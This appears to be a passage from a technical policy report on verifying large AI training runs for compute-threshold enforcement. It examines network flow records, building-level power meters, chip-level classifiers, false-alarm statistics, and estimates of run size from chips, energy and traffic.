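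New kinds of switches may record less. Yoon and Yu propose sending key-value caches through optical circuit switches, which use mirrors or similar devices to direct light from one fibre to another. Such a switch doesn't read packets, so it can't count the bytes in each transfer. Its controller would still have a record of which chips it connected and when, and the provider might be able to get the byte counts from the servers' network cards, though those counts are easier to falsify.

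Training methods that communicate rarely are a more serious problem. Each copy of the model trains separately for many steps before the copies combine their changes, instead of exchanging gradients after every step. Researchers developed these methods to train over slow connections, including between data centres. If the copies in the 1,024-chip example combined their changes every 500 steps, the exchange would happen about every 33 minutes. A one-minute sample would miss it about 97% of the time, and LLMPrism would probably report 16 jobs of 64 chips instead of one job of 1,024.

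Longer records would help. A day of traffic would contain about 43 of these exchanges, and flow records are small enough for providers to store for weeks. Even between exchanges, the chips would look as if they were training, because each copy would still send pipeline traffic between its own servers at every step. The provider might misjudge the size of the run, which compute thresholds depend on. If the copies are in different data centres, their operators would have to combine their records. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

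An operator under suspicion could falsify flow records, just as it could falsify NVML readings. Baker and colleagues suggest using network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and that both sides inspect in advance. Taps capture the content of the traffic, which flow records omit, so a secure computer could compare it with the work the operator declared. Some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware. Even with a record of everything the chips sent one another, nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that they ran only the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

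## Power drawn by clusters and buildings

Installing a probe on every chip or a tap on every link in a large data centre would take a huge amount of work. An inspector would need far fewer meters on the cables that supply racks or whole buildings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. It has five buildings with 12 main switchboards each, so 60 meters would cover the site, with an average of about 1,400 GPUs behind each meter. As with a current probe, the operator's software couldn't change the readings. But each meter would give only a total, and how much an inspector could learn from it depends on whether the chips' power rises and falls together.

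### How the power of many chips adds up

In synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until all of them have exchanged gradients. Their power therefore rises and falls at the same time, high while they compute and low while they wait. Chips that answer separate users' requests don't need to synchronize, so one chip's power often peaks while another's is low.

Let s be the standard deviation of one chip's power, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. For n chips, the fluctuation of the total is:

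synchronized chips: n × s

independent chips: √n × s

The second formula holds because the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent quantities add. The total variance is n × s², so the standard deviation is √n × s. Average power grows in proportion to n in both cases. As the cluster grows, synchronized swings therefore stay the same size relative to average power, while independent swings shrink relative to it.

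The power draw of chips can also rise and fall together within groups, for example when eight chips serve one model. If each group has g chips and the groups are independent of each other, the total fluctuation is √(n × g) × s.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives the numbers for an example. An H100 that alternates between its 700-watt maximum and about 100 watts changes the load on the grid by 667 watts, including losses in the power supply. If the high-power phase takes up 80% of each step, the chip draws 644 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 267 watts. This is how 10,000 such chips would add up:

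| Which chips rise and fall together | Fluctuation of the total | Share of average power (6.4 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, in one training job | 2.7 MW | 41% |
| Groups of 1,000, in ten separate training jobs | 840 kW | 13% |
| Groups of eight, each serving its own users | 75 kW | 1.2% |
| None | 27 kW | 0.4% |

The training job's power fluctuates 100 times as much as that of the independent chips, even though each chip behaves the same way in both cases. The ten separate jobs show that the fluctuation depends on the size of each job as well as on the total number of chips in training.

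The example may exaggerate how far power falls while chips wait. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues write in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that power can fall close to the idle level. Kimpson and colleagues assume a drop of only about 30%, based on published measurements. With that smaller drop, the single job's power would fluctuate by about 0.9 MW, still far more than the power of independent chips would.

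Most of the rhythm in a building's power comes from chips waiting for one another. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the card drew about 370 watts and each step changed that by only a few watts, because the card had no others to wait for. The building's rhythm is therefore a different signal from the quiet optimizer update in one chip's supply current. The rhythm indicates synchronized work, which includes many large simulations as well as training.

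### Measurements from servers and clusters

In 2023, Patel and colleagues measured the power drawn by language models in Microsoft's cloud while developing POLCA, a system for fitting more servers onto the same power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. At peak, training left about 3% of the available power unused, while inference left about 21%. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, so the larger margin suggests that their peaks rarely coincided. POLCA used this margin to increase the capacity of inference clusters by about 30%.

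These are the Microsoft measurements that Rahman and Tajdari cite, and they show that training and inference can differ at the scale of a cluster. But a training cluster with a fifth of its servers switched off would also peak at about 7.9 MW. An inspector would have to know how many servers were running before drawing any conclusion from the peak.

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100 GPUs as it trained an image classifier and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Power peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW, even with the GPUs almost fully busy. At 700 watts each, the GPUs could account for at most 5.6 kW of that, so at least a third went to the rest of the server. Increasing the batch size from 512 to 4,096 images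 cut the energy needed to train the image classifier by three quarters. Neither peak power nor total energy therefore has a fixed relationship to the work done. The experiment didn't measure inference, which may draw power differently on the same server.

Vercellino and colleagues provide a partial test of the formula. They measured GPU and CPU power ten times a second on a supercomputer at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, whose GPU servers have four H100s each. They ran low-rank fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 to 16 servers and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 1 to 16. In both cases, the standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers' power rises and falls together. Going from 2 servers to 16 should then multiply the standard deviation by eight, compared with about 2.8 if each server's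 power varies independently.

The proportional growth in standard deviation is consistent with synchronized training, but it doesn't prove that the servers ran individual training steps in sync. The researchers calculated the standard deviation over each whole session, including about three minutes of loading at the start of the fine-tuning sessions. Servers that load data together and pause together to evaluate the model would also produce proportional growth. In the 16-server Stable Diffusion run, power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, and the researchers attribute those swings largely to evaluation, when the model runs inference to generate images. A classifier that associated wide swings with training would label this recording correctly, but it would be relying largely on swings caused by inference.

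The offline inference recordings come from one server, so they can't show how far separate requests average out. The paper's power profiles for whole facilities come from a computer model that combines the server recordings with assumed patterns of use.

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. The power alternated between high and low levels, with most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 hertz. They write that the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs and can reach tens of megawatts in a single data centre. This is strong evidence that training's regular power swings remain visible in the combined power of a real cluster. However, they don't include a recording of inference on the same racks.

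Papers on the electricity grid describe similar swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the load can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a large job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. Both papers cite earlier work for these figures, so the figures aren't independent measurements of what a particular site was running.

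### Smoothing the load to protect the grid

Operators have two good reasons to remove these swings. Power stations can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. Repeated swings can also cause resonance, in which small regular pushes build up into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues report that long transmission lines can resonate below 1 hertz, neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 hertz, and turbine shafts from about 7 hertz. The power drawn by training fluctuates in the first two ranges.

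In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations that ended only when operators took the unit out of service. Its output was swinging by about 200 MW. About 300,000 synchronized H100s would produce swings of that size if the power draw of each changed by 667 watts.

Utilities can therefore limit how quickly a customer's demand changes, how far it varies, and how strongly it fluctuates at particular frequencies. Microsoft had to stabilize the load to run its largest AI supercomputers, according to a company blog post by BrijeshW (2025), *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

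The first uses their software, Firefly, which monitors the GPU's activity and runs extra matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. This can keep power at the GPU's maximum rating throughout, but it slows training by up to 5% and wastes energy.

GB200 GPUs can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits on how quickly power may rise or fall. When the researchers simulated a minimum of 90% of the GPU's rated power on their recorded training job, energy use increased by 10.5%.

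The third method is to store energy in the rack. The storage charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute, so the rack draws steadier power without wasting energy on dummy calculations. The researchers recommend combining rack storage with one of the other methods. *EasyRider* (2026) also aims to reduce the power swings of large training jobs.

Smoothing weakens the evidence even when the operator has nothing to hide, but doesn't always eliminate it. If the 700-watt chips in the earlier example had a minimum power of 90% of their rating, their power would vary by 70 watts instead of 600, ignoring brief peaks above the rating. The fluctuation of 10,000 chips would fall from 2.7 MW to about 310 kW, still four times that of inference servers with eight chips each. Software that holds power at the maximum would leave much less fluctuation to detect.

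Moving the meter could help when energy storage smooths the load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering between the storage and the chips, where the load still fluctuates, or metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. At the Meta site, which has 36 GPUs per compute rack, if the storage were in the racks, this would mean metering about 2,300 racks instead of 60 switchboards. Moving the meter doesn't help against the other two methods, because the GPUs themselves draw the extra power.

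A site with large, regular swings in power is probably running synchronized work. A site that draws steady power could be running inference, or it could be training with power-smoothing equipment that its electricity company required. Choukse and colleagues published readings from H100s, but the smoothing feature arrived with the GB200, so newer training clusters may be harder to recognize from their power than those readings suggest.

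### Mixed sites, cooling and the daily cycle

Most sites run more than one kind of work. Suppose 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are training one model and the rest serve users in groups of eight. Using the same figures per chip, training would contribute a fluctuation of 2.7 MW and inference about 230 kW. A tenth of the chips would produce most of the short-term fluctuation. This makes a building meter more useful on mixed sites than you would expect from average power alone, provided the inference servers' power varies independently and the operator doesn't smooth the load.

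Forbidden training is harder to find on a site that is allowed to do some training. Permitted fine-tuning jobs also make power rise and fall rhythmically, and the meter can't identify which model is being trained. The strength of the rhythm doesn't reliably indicate the size of the job either, because it also depends on how far power drops between steps and how much smoothing the operator uses.

Cooling mainly affects average power. The planners of the Meta site set aside about 300 kW per switchboard for cooling and other mechanical systems, or 18 MW in total. Cooling demand rose in summer and sometimes briefly exceeded the plan. These changes are slow compared with a training step, so they shouldn't interfere much with detecting the power pattern that repeats with each step. But if a site drew several megawatts more in July than in April, an inspector couldn't tell from the total whether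 the site had started training or the weather had become hotter.

An operator's meters can disagree. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in their racks consistently overestimated consumption, so they rely on sensors in the electrical panels that supply the racks. An inspector who compared power-supply readings from one site with panel readings from another could mistake a difference between meters for a difference in workload.

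User demand also rises and falls over the day because millions of people in the same region wake, work and sleep at similar times, even though their requests may be independent from second to second. This daily variation doesn't average out as a service grows. It is slow enough to appear in readings taken every 15 minutes, which are too infrequent to show training steps.

A strong daily cycle in a site's power draw would be good evidence that much of the power goes to serving users. The absence of a cycle would be much weaker evidence against this, because the service might have users around the world, or its operator might process stored documents at night to keep the chips busy. The operator might also train models at night and serve users during the day, which would make average power flatter.

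Large changes in power can also be unrelated to what the chips compute. Vercellino and colleagues mention a 2024 incident in Virginia in which data-centre demand fell by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds after a fault on a transmission line. Automatic switches can disconnect data centres from the grid to protect their equipment. An inspector would need records of such events to avoid mistaking one for the end of a huge training job.

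### A detector tested on simulated power

No published study appears to have tested how often a classifier can distinguish AI training from inference using labelled power recordings from racks or buildings. The measurements above show visible differences between particular workloads, but not how accurately a classifier could tell them apart. Copos and Peisert tested a classifier on a rack's power, but its task was to recognize scientific programs running on ordinary processors. Mughees and colleagues added up the power of 448 GPUs, but only to forecast the total.

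Kimpson and colleagues came closest, with a detector for building-level power that they tested on simulated data. The simulated site uses 90% of its AI power for either one large training run or inference. In both cases, four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest, so detecting that some training is happening isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, each lasting 16 seconds. In every frame, it measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz relative to the median. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

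score = (sum of log strengths along the path − total size of the jumps in frequency) / number of frames

The detector measures jumps in the strongest frequency in steps of one-sixteenth of a hertz. It can therefore follow a rhythm that gradually speeds up or slows down, while random fluctuations rarely score high because their strongest frequency keeps jumping. Following changes in rhythm matters because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole training run for seconds to hours.

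Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector falsely flagged 1% of windows without the large training run. At that threshold, it flagged every training window when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency flagged 98% of training windows with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining the day's windows into one verdict reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days. Within a day, the combined test caught 87% of the simulated runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers tried.

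The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages, which hide steps that last about a second. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, so their ordinary records wouldn't be enough.

In the simulation, smoothing that removed half of the fluctuation near the training frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% to 100% of the fluctuation at around 1 hertz reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. The simulation didn't include enough energy storage to flatten the load completely.

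The simulated training steps last between about 0.7 and 2 seconds, but real ones can take up to ten seconds. The four-second step in the earlier 1,024-chip example repeats at 0.25 hertz, just below the detector's range. The detector might still find it, because a load that switches between two levels also fluctuates at multiples of its main frequency. If the high-power phase lasts for 80% of the step, the fluctuation at 0.5 hertz is about four-fifths as strong as the one at 0.25 hertz. For longer steps, an inspector could use longer frames to search lower frequencies.

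The biggest weakness is the simulated inference. The training model comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which bases the length of the high-power phase on GPU measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. They made inference fluctuate strongly, which makes the test harder, but they also modeled decode as noise without a regular rhythm, which is the difference the detector looks for. The 96% result therefore shows that the detector can find a drifting rhythm in strong noise. It is not known how often real inference lacks such a rhythm.

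Kimpson and colleagues give examples of inference that might be periodic. Servers that only do prefill under constant load, or that process a large batch of documents, may repeat the same operations at regular intervals. A GPU's power controller can also cause regular oscillations in power, as it did on their A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz. Controllers on different cards should be independent, so their combined oscillation would grow only with the square root of the number of cards and matter less in a large cluster.

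Vercellino and colleagues' public recordings could provide a first test with real data, since their ten readings a second are fast enough for the detector. A researcher could simulate a cluster by adding up inference recordings with random starting times, then compare the total with the power drawn by training on 16 servers. The test would cover only 64 GPUs, and the random starting times would make the simulated servers independent of one another. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter, but say the necessary hardware isn't currently available.

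## From one chip's label to a finding about a large training run

To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator has to show that thousands of chips spent weeks or months training one model. A classifier labels a few seconds of one chip's work. Getting from such labels to that finding takes several steps of reasoning, and each adds errors.

### How often a flag is right

Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.90% and a false-positive rate of 3.06% for their classifier of chip counters. They also report a precision of 97.39%, so about 97 of every 100 flags were right. Taken together, these figures imply that about 54% of the test windows were training. In most data centres the share is probably very different, and precision changes with it:

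| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per 100,000 windows | False flags per 100,000 windows | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,450 | 1,530 | 97% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

When a window is flagged as training, the odds that it is training are multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, here 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. If one window in a hundred is training, the odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and about 32 to 99 after it, which is a probability of about 25%.

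The lack of a flag is stronger evidence against training than a flag is for it. It divides the odds of training by about 88, so at the same site only about one unflagged window in 8,700 would be training.

A regulator could require a higher score before raising an alarm. If one window in a hundred is training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% for 90% of flags to be right, even if recall stayed the same, and a stricter threshold would normally lower recall too. Rahman and Tajdari describe the score as a calibrated probability, but calibration also depends on the mix of work. If a classifier learned from equal amounts of training and other work, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favor of training in that mix. Where one window in a hundred is training, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 8%.

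### False alarms on 10,000 chips

Suppose 10,000 chips run only inference. At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, the classifier would raise about 306 false flags per window, or about 880,000 a day, which is too many to investigate individually.

Kimpson's signature check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If the rate per chip were the same across 10,000 chips, the check would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day.

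One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Kimpson's 95% upper bounds are 0.6 alarms an hour for an idle chip and 6.3 for one generating text. At those rates, 10,000 chips would produce 6,000 alarms an hour if all were idle and 63,000 if all were generating text. The true rates could also be far below one alarm in 8.8 hours.

Confirming a low false-alarm rate would take a lot of recording. If a monitor runs for T hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T per hour. To show that 10,000 chips would raise at most one false alarm a day in total, a tester would need 720,000 chip-hours without one. Recording that much would take 82 years on one chip but three days on 10,000. The test is practical on a real cluster, as long as inspectors have some other way of knowing that the cluster isn't training during those three days.

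### Pooling chips with independent errors

In a large run, many chips do the same kind of work at the same time, so an inspector can judge them together. Suppose five chips belong to one job, and the inspector treats the job as training only if the classifier flags at least three of them. If the chips' errors are independent and each has a false-positive rate p, the rate for the group is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

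With p = 0.0306, that comes to 0.027%, about a hundredth of the rate for one chip. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that one job in a hundred is training.

| Chips judged together | Flags required | False-positive rate | Recall | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.06% | 98.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.28% | 99.96% | 79% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.027% | 99.999% | 97% |

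A vote among five chips is enough to turn an unreliable alarm into a reliable one, and a large run has thousands of chips. But the result depends on how many flags the voting rule requires. If the inspector treated a single flag among 100 chips as proof of training, about 96% of 100-chip jobs that weren't training would be wrongly classified as training in any given window.

### When every chip runs the same misread workload

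Independence is a fair assumption for brief, random errors. It fails when the classifier consistently misreads a particular program, because it then makes the same error on every chip that runs the program. For example, Kimpson found that a published classifier labelled all of his prefill recordings as training. If an operator used 1,000 chips only for prefill and the classifier misread them in the same way, it would label all 1,000 as training, and the vote would be unanimously wrong.

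In the extreme case, the whole 3.06% comes from programs that the classifier always misclassifies. These programs make up 3.06% of the innocent jobs, and the classifier labels the others correctly every time. Every chip from a misclassified job is flagged, so the false-positive rate stays at 3.06% however many chips the inspector pools, and only a quarter of the flags are right.

The classifier's errors are probably partly random and partly shared by every chip in a job. Suppose it misreads 1% of innocent jobs on every chip, and its other errors are random. A vote among five chips removes nearly all the random errors but leaves the 1%, so about half of the flags are right. Adding more chips doesn't raise that share.

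A standard formula gives a feel for how quickly correlation uses up the benefit. When the errors of any two chips have correlation ρ, the average over n chips is about as reliable as the average over this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand chips are worth about ten independent chips, and so are ten thousand.

Pooling over time has the same weakness. Kimpson and colleagues pooled a day of power readings from a building. They compared each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows from a site without a large training run, and calculated p, roughly the share of simulated windows that scored at least as high. They then multiplied the values of 1/(2√p) for successive windows, and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical window with no large training run has p = 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.7, while a window with p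 = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the windows at a site without a large run are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm there stays below one in a thousand, however long the inspector watches.

But if the site is processing a huge batch of documents in a regular cycle, and every window lands in the top 1%, the total goes 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125, and the alarm sounds after 25 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated like this, for example because the same background work continues for weeks, and that a verifier would have to calibrate the test on the site's own readings.

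Correlated errors are easier to investigate because they share a cause. If one prefill program triggers alarms on 1,000 chips, inspectors need to examine the program only once. They could also find many such errors in advance by testing the monitor on declared work that is new to it, as Kimpson recommends. But they couldn't safely ignore every later alarm of the same kind, because the classifier can't distinguish that program from training.

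### One chip or thousands

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses the optimizer update, visible in a chip's current, as its main sign of training. A clear update is good evidence that the chip was training something, but it doesn't show which model or whether any other chip took part.

Suppose inspectors correctly label 10,000 chips as training for 100 days. If each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, together they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the chips all trained one model, its training used about three and a half times the European threshold. If 1,250 customers each trained a separate model on an eight-chip server, the labels are the same, but each model took about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold.

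Only evidence that links the chips can separate these cases. Flow records are the most direct evidence, because they show which chips exchange data. The timing of updates might also help, because the chips in a synchronous run update together. Two unrelated jobs with steps of 4.00 and 4.01 seconds might start out synchronized, but they would be half a step apart after 13 minutes. To compare timing, an inspector would need probes on many chips with a common clock, whereas the experiments so far used a single probe.

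| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counters or current from one chip | The chip was probably training | Which model it trained, and whether other chips took part |
| Labels for many chips | Roughly how much of the site is training | Whether the chips train one model or many |
| Updates at the same moments on many chips | The chips follow one schedule | Whether they exchange gradients |
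| Flow records | Which chips exchange data, how much and how regularly | Whether unfamiliar traffic is training, and whether a new job continues an old model |
| Building power | Much of the site works in step | Whether the work is training, and which chips do it |

I'd put the most weight on labels and flow records together, because each provides the main evidence the other lacks. The labels indicate that the chips are training, and the flow records indicate that they are working together.

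Neither proves that a job today is training the same model as a job last month. Large runs stop and restart, sometimes on different chips. Suppose 29,000 chips run ten training jobs of ten days each. The total is about 10^26 operations if every job continues the same model, but only 10^25 per model if each job starts a new one. The data a job loads when it starts could help distinguish these cases. To resume training of the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, the chips would have to load about 840 GB of 32-bit parameters and optimizer state. Fine-tuning a finished copy could start from 140 GB, and a new model would start from random numbers. An inspector could see the difference only if the flow records covered the storage network.

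### How large was the run?

Once an inspector has linked the chips, the size of the run follows from a simple formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization here means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the job achieves, which NVML's utilization reading doesn't measure.

At 40% of 10^15 operations per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chips. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates still has to guess the utilization, and any error in the guess carries straight through to the answer:

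| Utilization | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 100 days | Operations by 29,000 chips in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58,000 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 39,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 29,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 23,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 19,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The utilizations in the table are assumptions, not measurements of real runs. If the inspector knows only that utilization was between 30% and 50%, the run could be above or below a 10^26 threshold, but it would clearly be above the European one.

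Some conclusions require no guess. Because no chip can exceed its peak speed, performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes at least about 11,600 of these chips. But this minimum depends on the number format. An A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. If the chips in the example also ran twice as fast in an 8-bit format, the minimum would fall to about 5,800.

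The number of chips may be uncertain too, if it comes from labels. Let f be the share of chips that the classifier flags. The share that is really training is then:

(f − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If the classifier flags 10% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site as training, the published error rates imply that about 7.2%, or 7,200 chips, really are. If the false-positive rate on that site's inference work is actually 8%, the estimate falls to about 2,200, and sampling more chips wouldn't reveal that the published rate was wrong for that site.

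### Energy and traffic as checks on size

An inspector could estimate the number of operations from measured energy instead of guessing utilization, but the estimate would be imprecise because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. With 16-bit numbers alone, the energy still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values the chip was multiplying. A kilowatt-hour could therefore supply between 1.6 and 3.3 × 10^18 16-bit operations.

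The paper also calculates how much undeclared computation could escape notice if a verifier knows a chip's total energy use, the declared work and its number format. In the worst case, this amount is between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. It can exceed one because the undeclared work could use a faster format. The measurements come from single chips, and the paper does not settle whether the results hold for many chips. If the 0.41 figure held for 29,000 chips over 100 days, the computation that could escape notice would alone total about 10^26 operations.

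A verifier could narrow this by running the declared work again on its own hardware and measuring the resources it takes. That lowers the upper figure from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, and according to the paper, no method for determining that speed is ready. With all the further restrictions in the paper applied, the figure is 0.059. For 29,000 chips, that is still about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the European threshold.

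Network traffic might give a better estimate for some runs. In the 1,024-chip example, each chip sends about 4.1 GB of gradients per step, and 64 chips hold each copy of the model, so together they send 262 GB. Dividing by 1.875, the factor for an all-reduce among 16 copies, gives 140 GB of gradients, or 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the developer also declares four million tokens per step, the 6N rule gives 1.7 × 10^18 operations per step. The inspector can multiply this by the number of steps in the flow records to estimate the run's total operations without knowing the utilization.

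This is a calculation on paper, and a real run would complicate it. Gradients in 32 bits would double the apparent number of parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But this method's errors have different causes from those of the estimate based on chips and days, so if both give about 10^26, that is much more convincing than either result alone.

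The two methods can also differ without any wrongdoing, because chips that recompute activations do up to a third more arithmetic than the 6N rule counts. A rule that sets a threshold in operations therefore has to state whether recomputed operations count.

### Which label does the rule need?

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what the classifier should detect. Rahman and Tajdari count all fine-tuning as training, including low-rank fine-tuning. That label is right for a rule that forbids any change to a model, but it produces many irrelevant alarms for a rule about new frontier models. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter example on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/24,000 of the European threshold.

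Suppose 5% of a cloud provider's windows come from small fine-tuning jobs, 1% come from one very large training run, and the rest come from inference. At the published error rates, 67% of the windows the classifier flags as training would actually be training, but only 11% would be from the large run.

A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because it would still correctly flag the fine-tuning. A provider could first use flow records to set aside jobs that are too small to matter. New York's law makes this harder because it counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total. A job of 10^23 operations is trivial alone, but it could push a model that is just below the threshold over it. No measurement of that job would reveal the model's earlier total, so the provider would need the developer's records.

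For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the total includes the computation used to generate the model's own training text. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. If the model is trained once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of all operations. If it generates four attempts and is trained on only one, generation accounts for 57%. Generation's share of chip time could be much higher, because decode often leaves the arithmetic units idle while data is read from memory.

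A correct classifier would label the generating chips as inference, so an inspector who added up only the training windows would miss more than half of the computation in the second case. If the rule counts all the computation that went into the model, the inspector needs to know that the generating chips send their output to the training chips. Flow records are more useful for this than another label.

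The definition of a training window can affect the measured size of a run. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. That is sensible for testing a detector, but it excludes a five-second window in the middle of a ten-second step. Someone measuring the run's size has to include that window because it is still part of the run.

### Combining the channels

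Combining different instruments can help in the same way as pooling chips. Suppose an inspector acts only if both the chip classifier and Kimpson and colleagues' building-power detector flag a case as training. If the detector's simulated rates held (1% false alarms and 96% detection) and the two instruments' errors were independent, the combined false-positive rate would be about 0.03% and recall about 95%. If one case in a hundred were training, 97% of joint flags would be correct.

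Using different instruments doesn't guarantee independent errors. A large group of servers doing only prefill, for example, might fool both, so inspectors would have to test both on the same difficult workloads.

Requiring both instruments to agree would also lower the detection rate, which in tests on disguised training stayed high for most cases but fell to about half or below for the hardest unfamiliar ones. An inspector might therefore prefer to look more closely when either instrument raises a flag, and make accusations only when several kinds of evidence agree.

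Baker and colleagues propose a much broader combination for international agreements, aimed at projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three of their six layers are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors for physical signals such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. They want the layers to be largely independent, so that a failure in one doesn't undermine the rest.

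Classification has only a small role in their sensor layer. The verifier repeats random segments of the declared work on a separate, trusted cluster, then uses physical measurements to judge whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time. Warning signs include declared work that runs more slowly than it should and chips that use more power than the work requires.

Repeating segments could take fairly little compute. If 5% of the declared segments were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. In the 1,024-chip example, a 100-day run has about two million steps. Repeating 59 segments of 100 steps each would take a cluster a tenth of the size less than three days. But a match isn't conclusive, and Baker and colleagues say verifiers would need further tests to make sure the operator had done the declared work.

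They also acknowledge that measuring from outside has limits. Keeping errors small might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be much easier but less precise. They think such methods suit cases where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. 5% of a 100,000-chip site is 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. They expect even small errors to matter more over time, as developers need less computation to reach a given capability and have more of it available.

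Scher and Thiergart would combine signature checks with their proposed limits on the connections between groups of chips. The limits complement classification well because they would make a large training run difficult even if every label were wrong. According to Kimpson's summary of their doubts, verifiers would still have to determine how stable the signatures are, how finely to define a workload, and how often to investigate an alarm.

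People could provide some information that sensors can't. An engineer is likely to know whether 29,000 chips were used for one model or ten over the summer, and whether a job that started in August continued the one from July. Baker and colleagues consider the verification layers that rely on personnel the most readily available, though their reliability depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

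For ambiguous findings, they suggest that a verifier first ask for clarification, then run a focused investigation. If that doesn't settle the matter, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, then a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. This order suits evidence from classifiers because, when only a quarter of flags are right, a single flag justifies asking which program was running but not shutting down the cluster.
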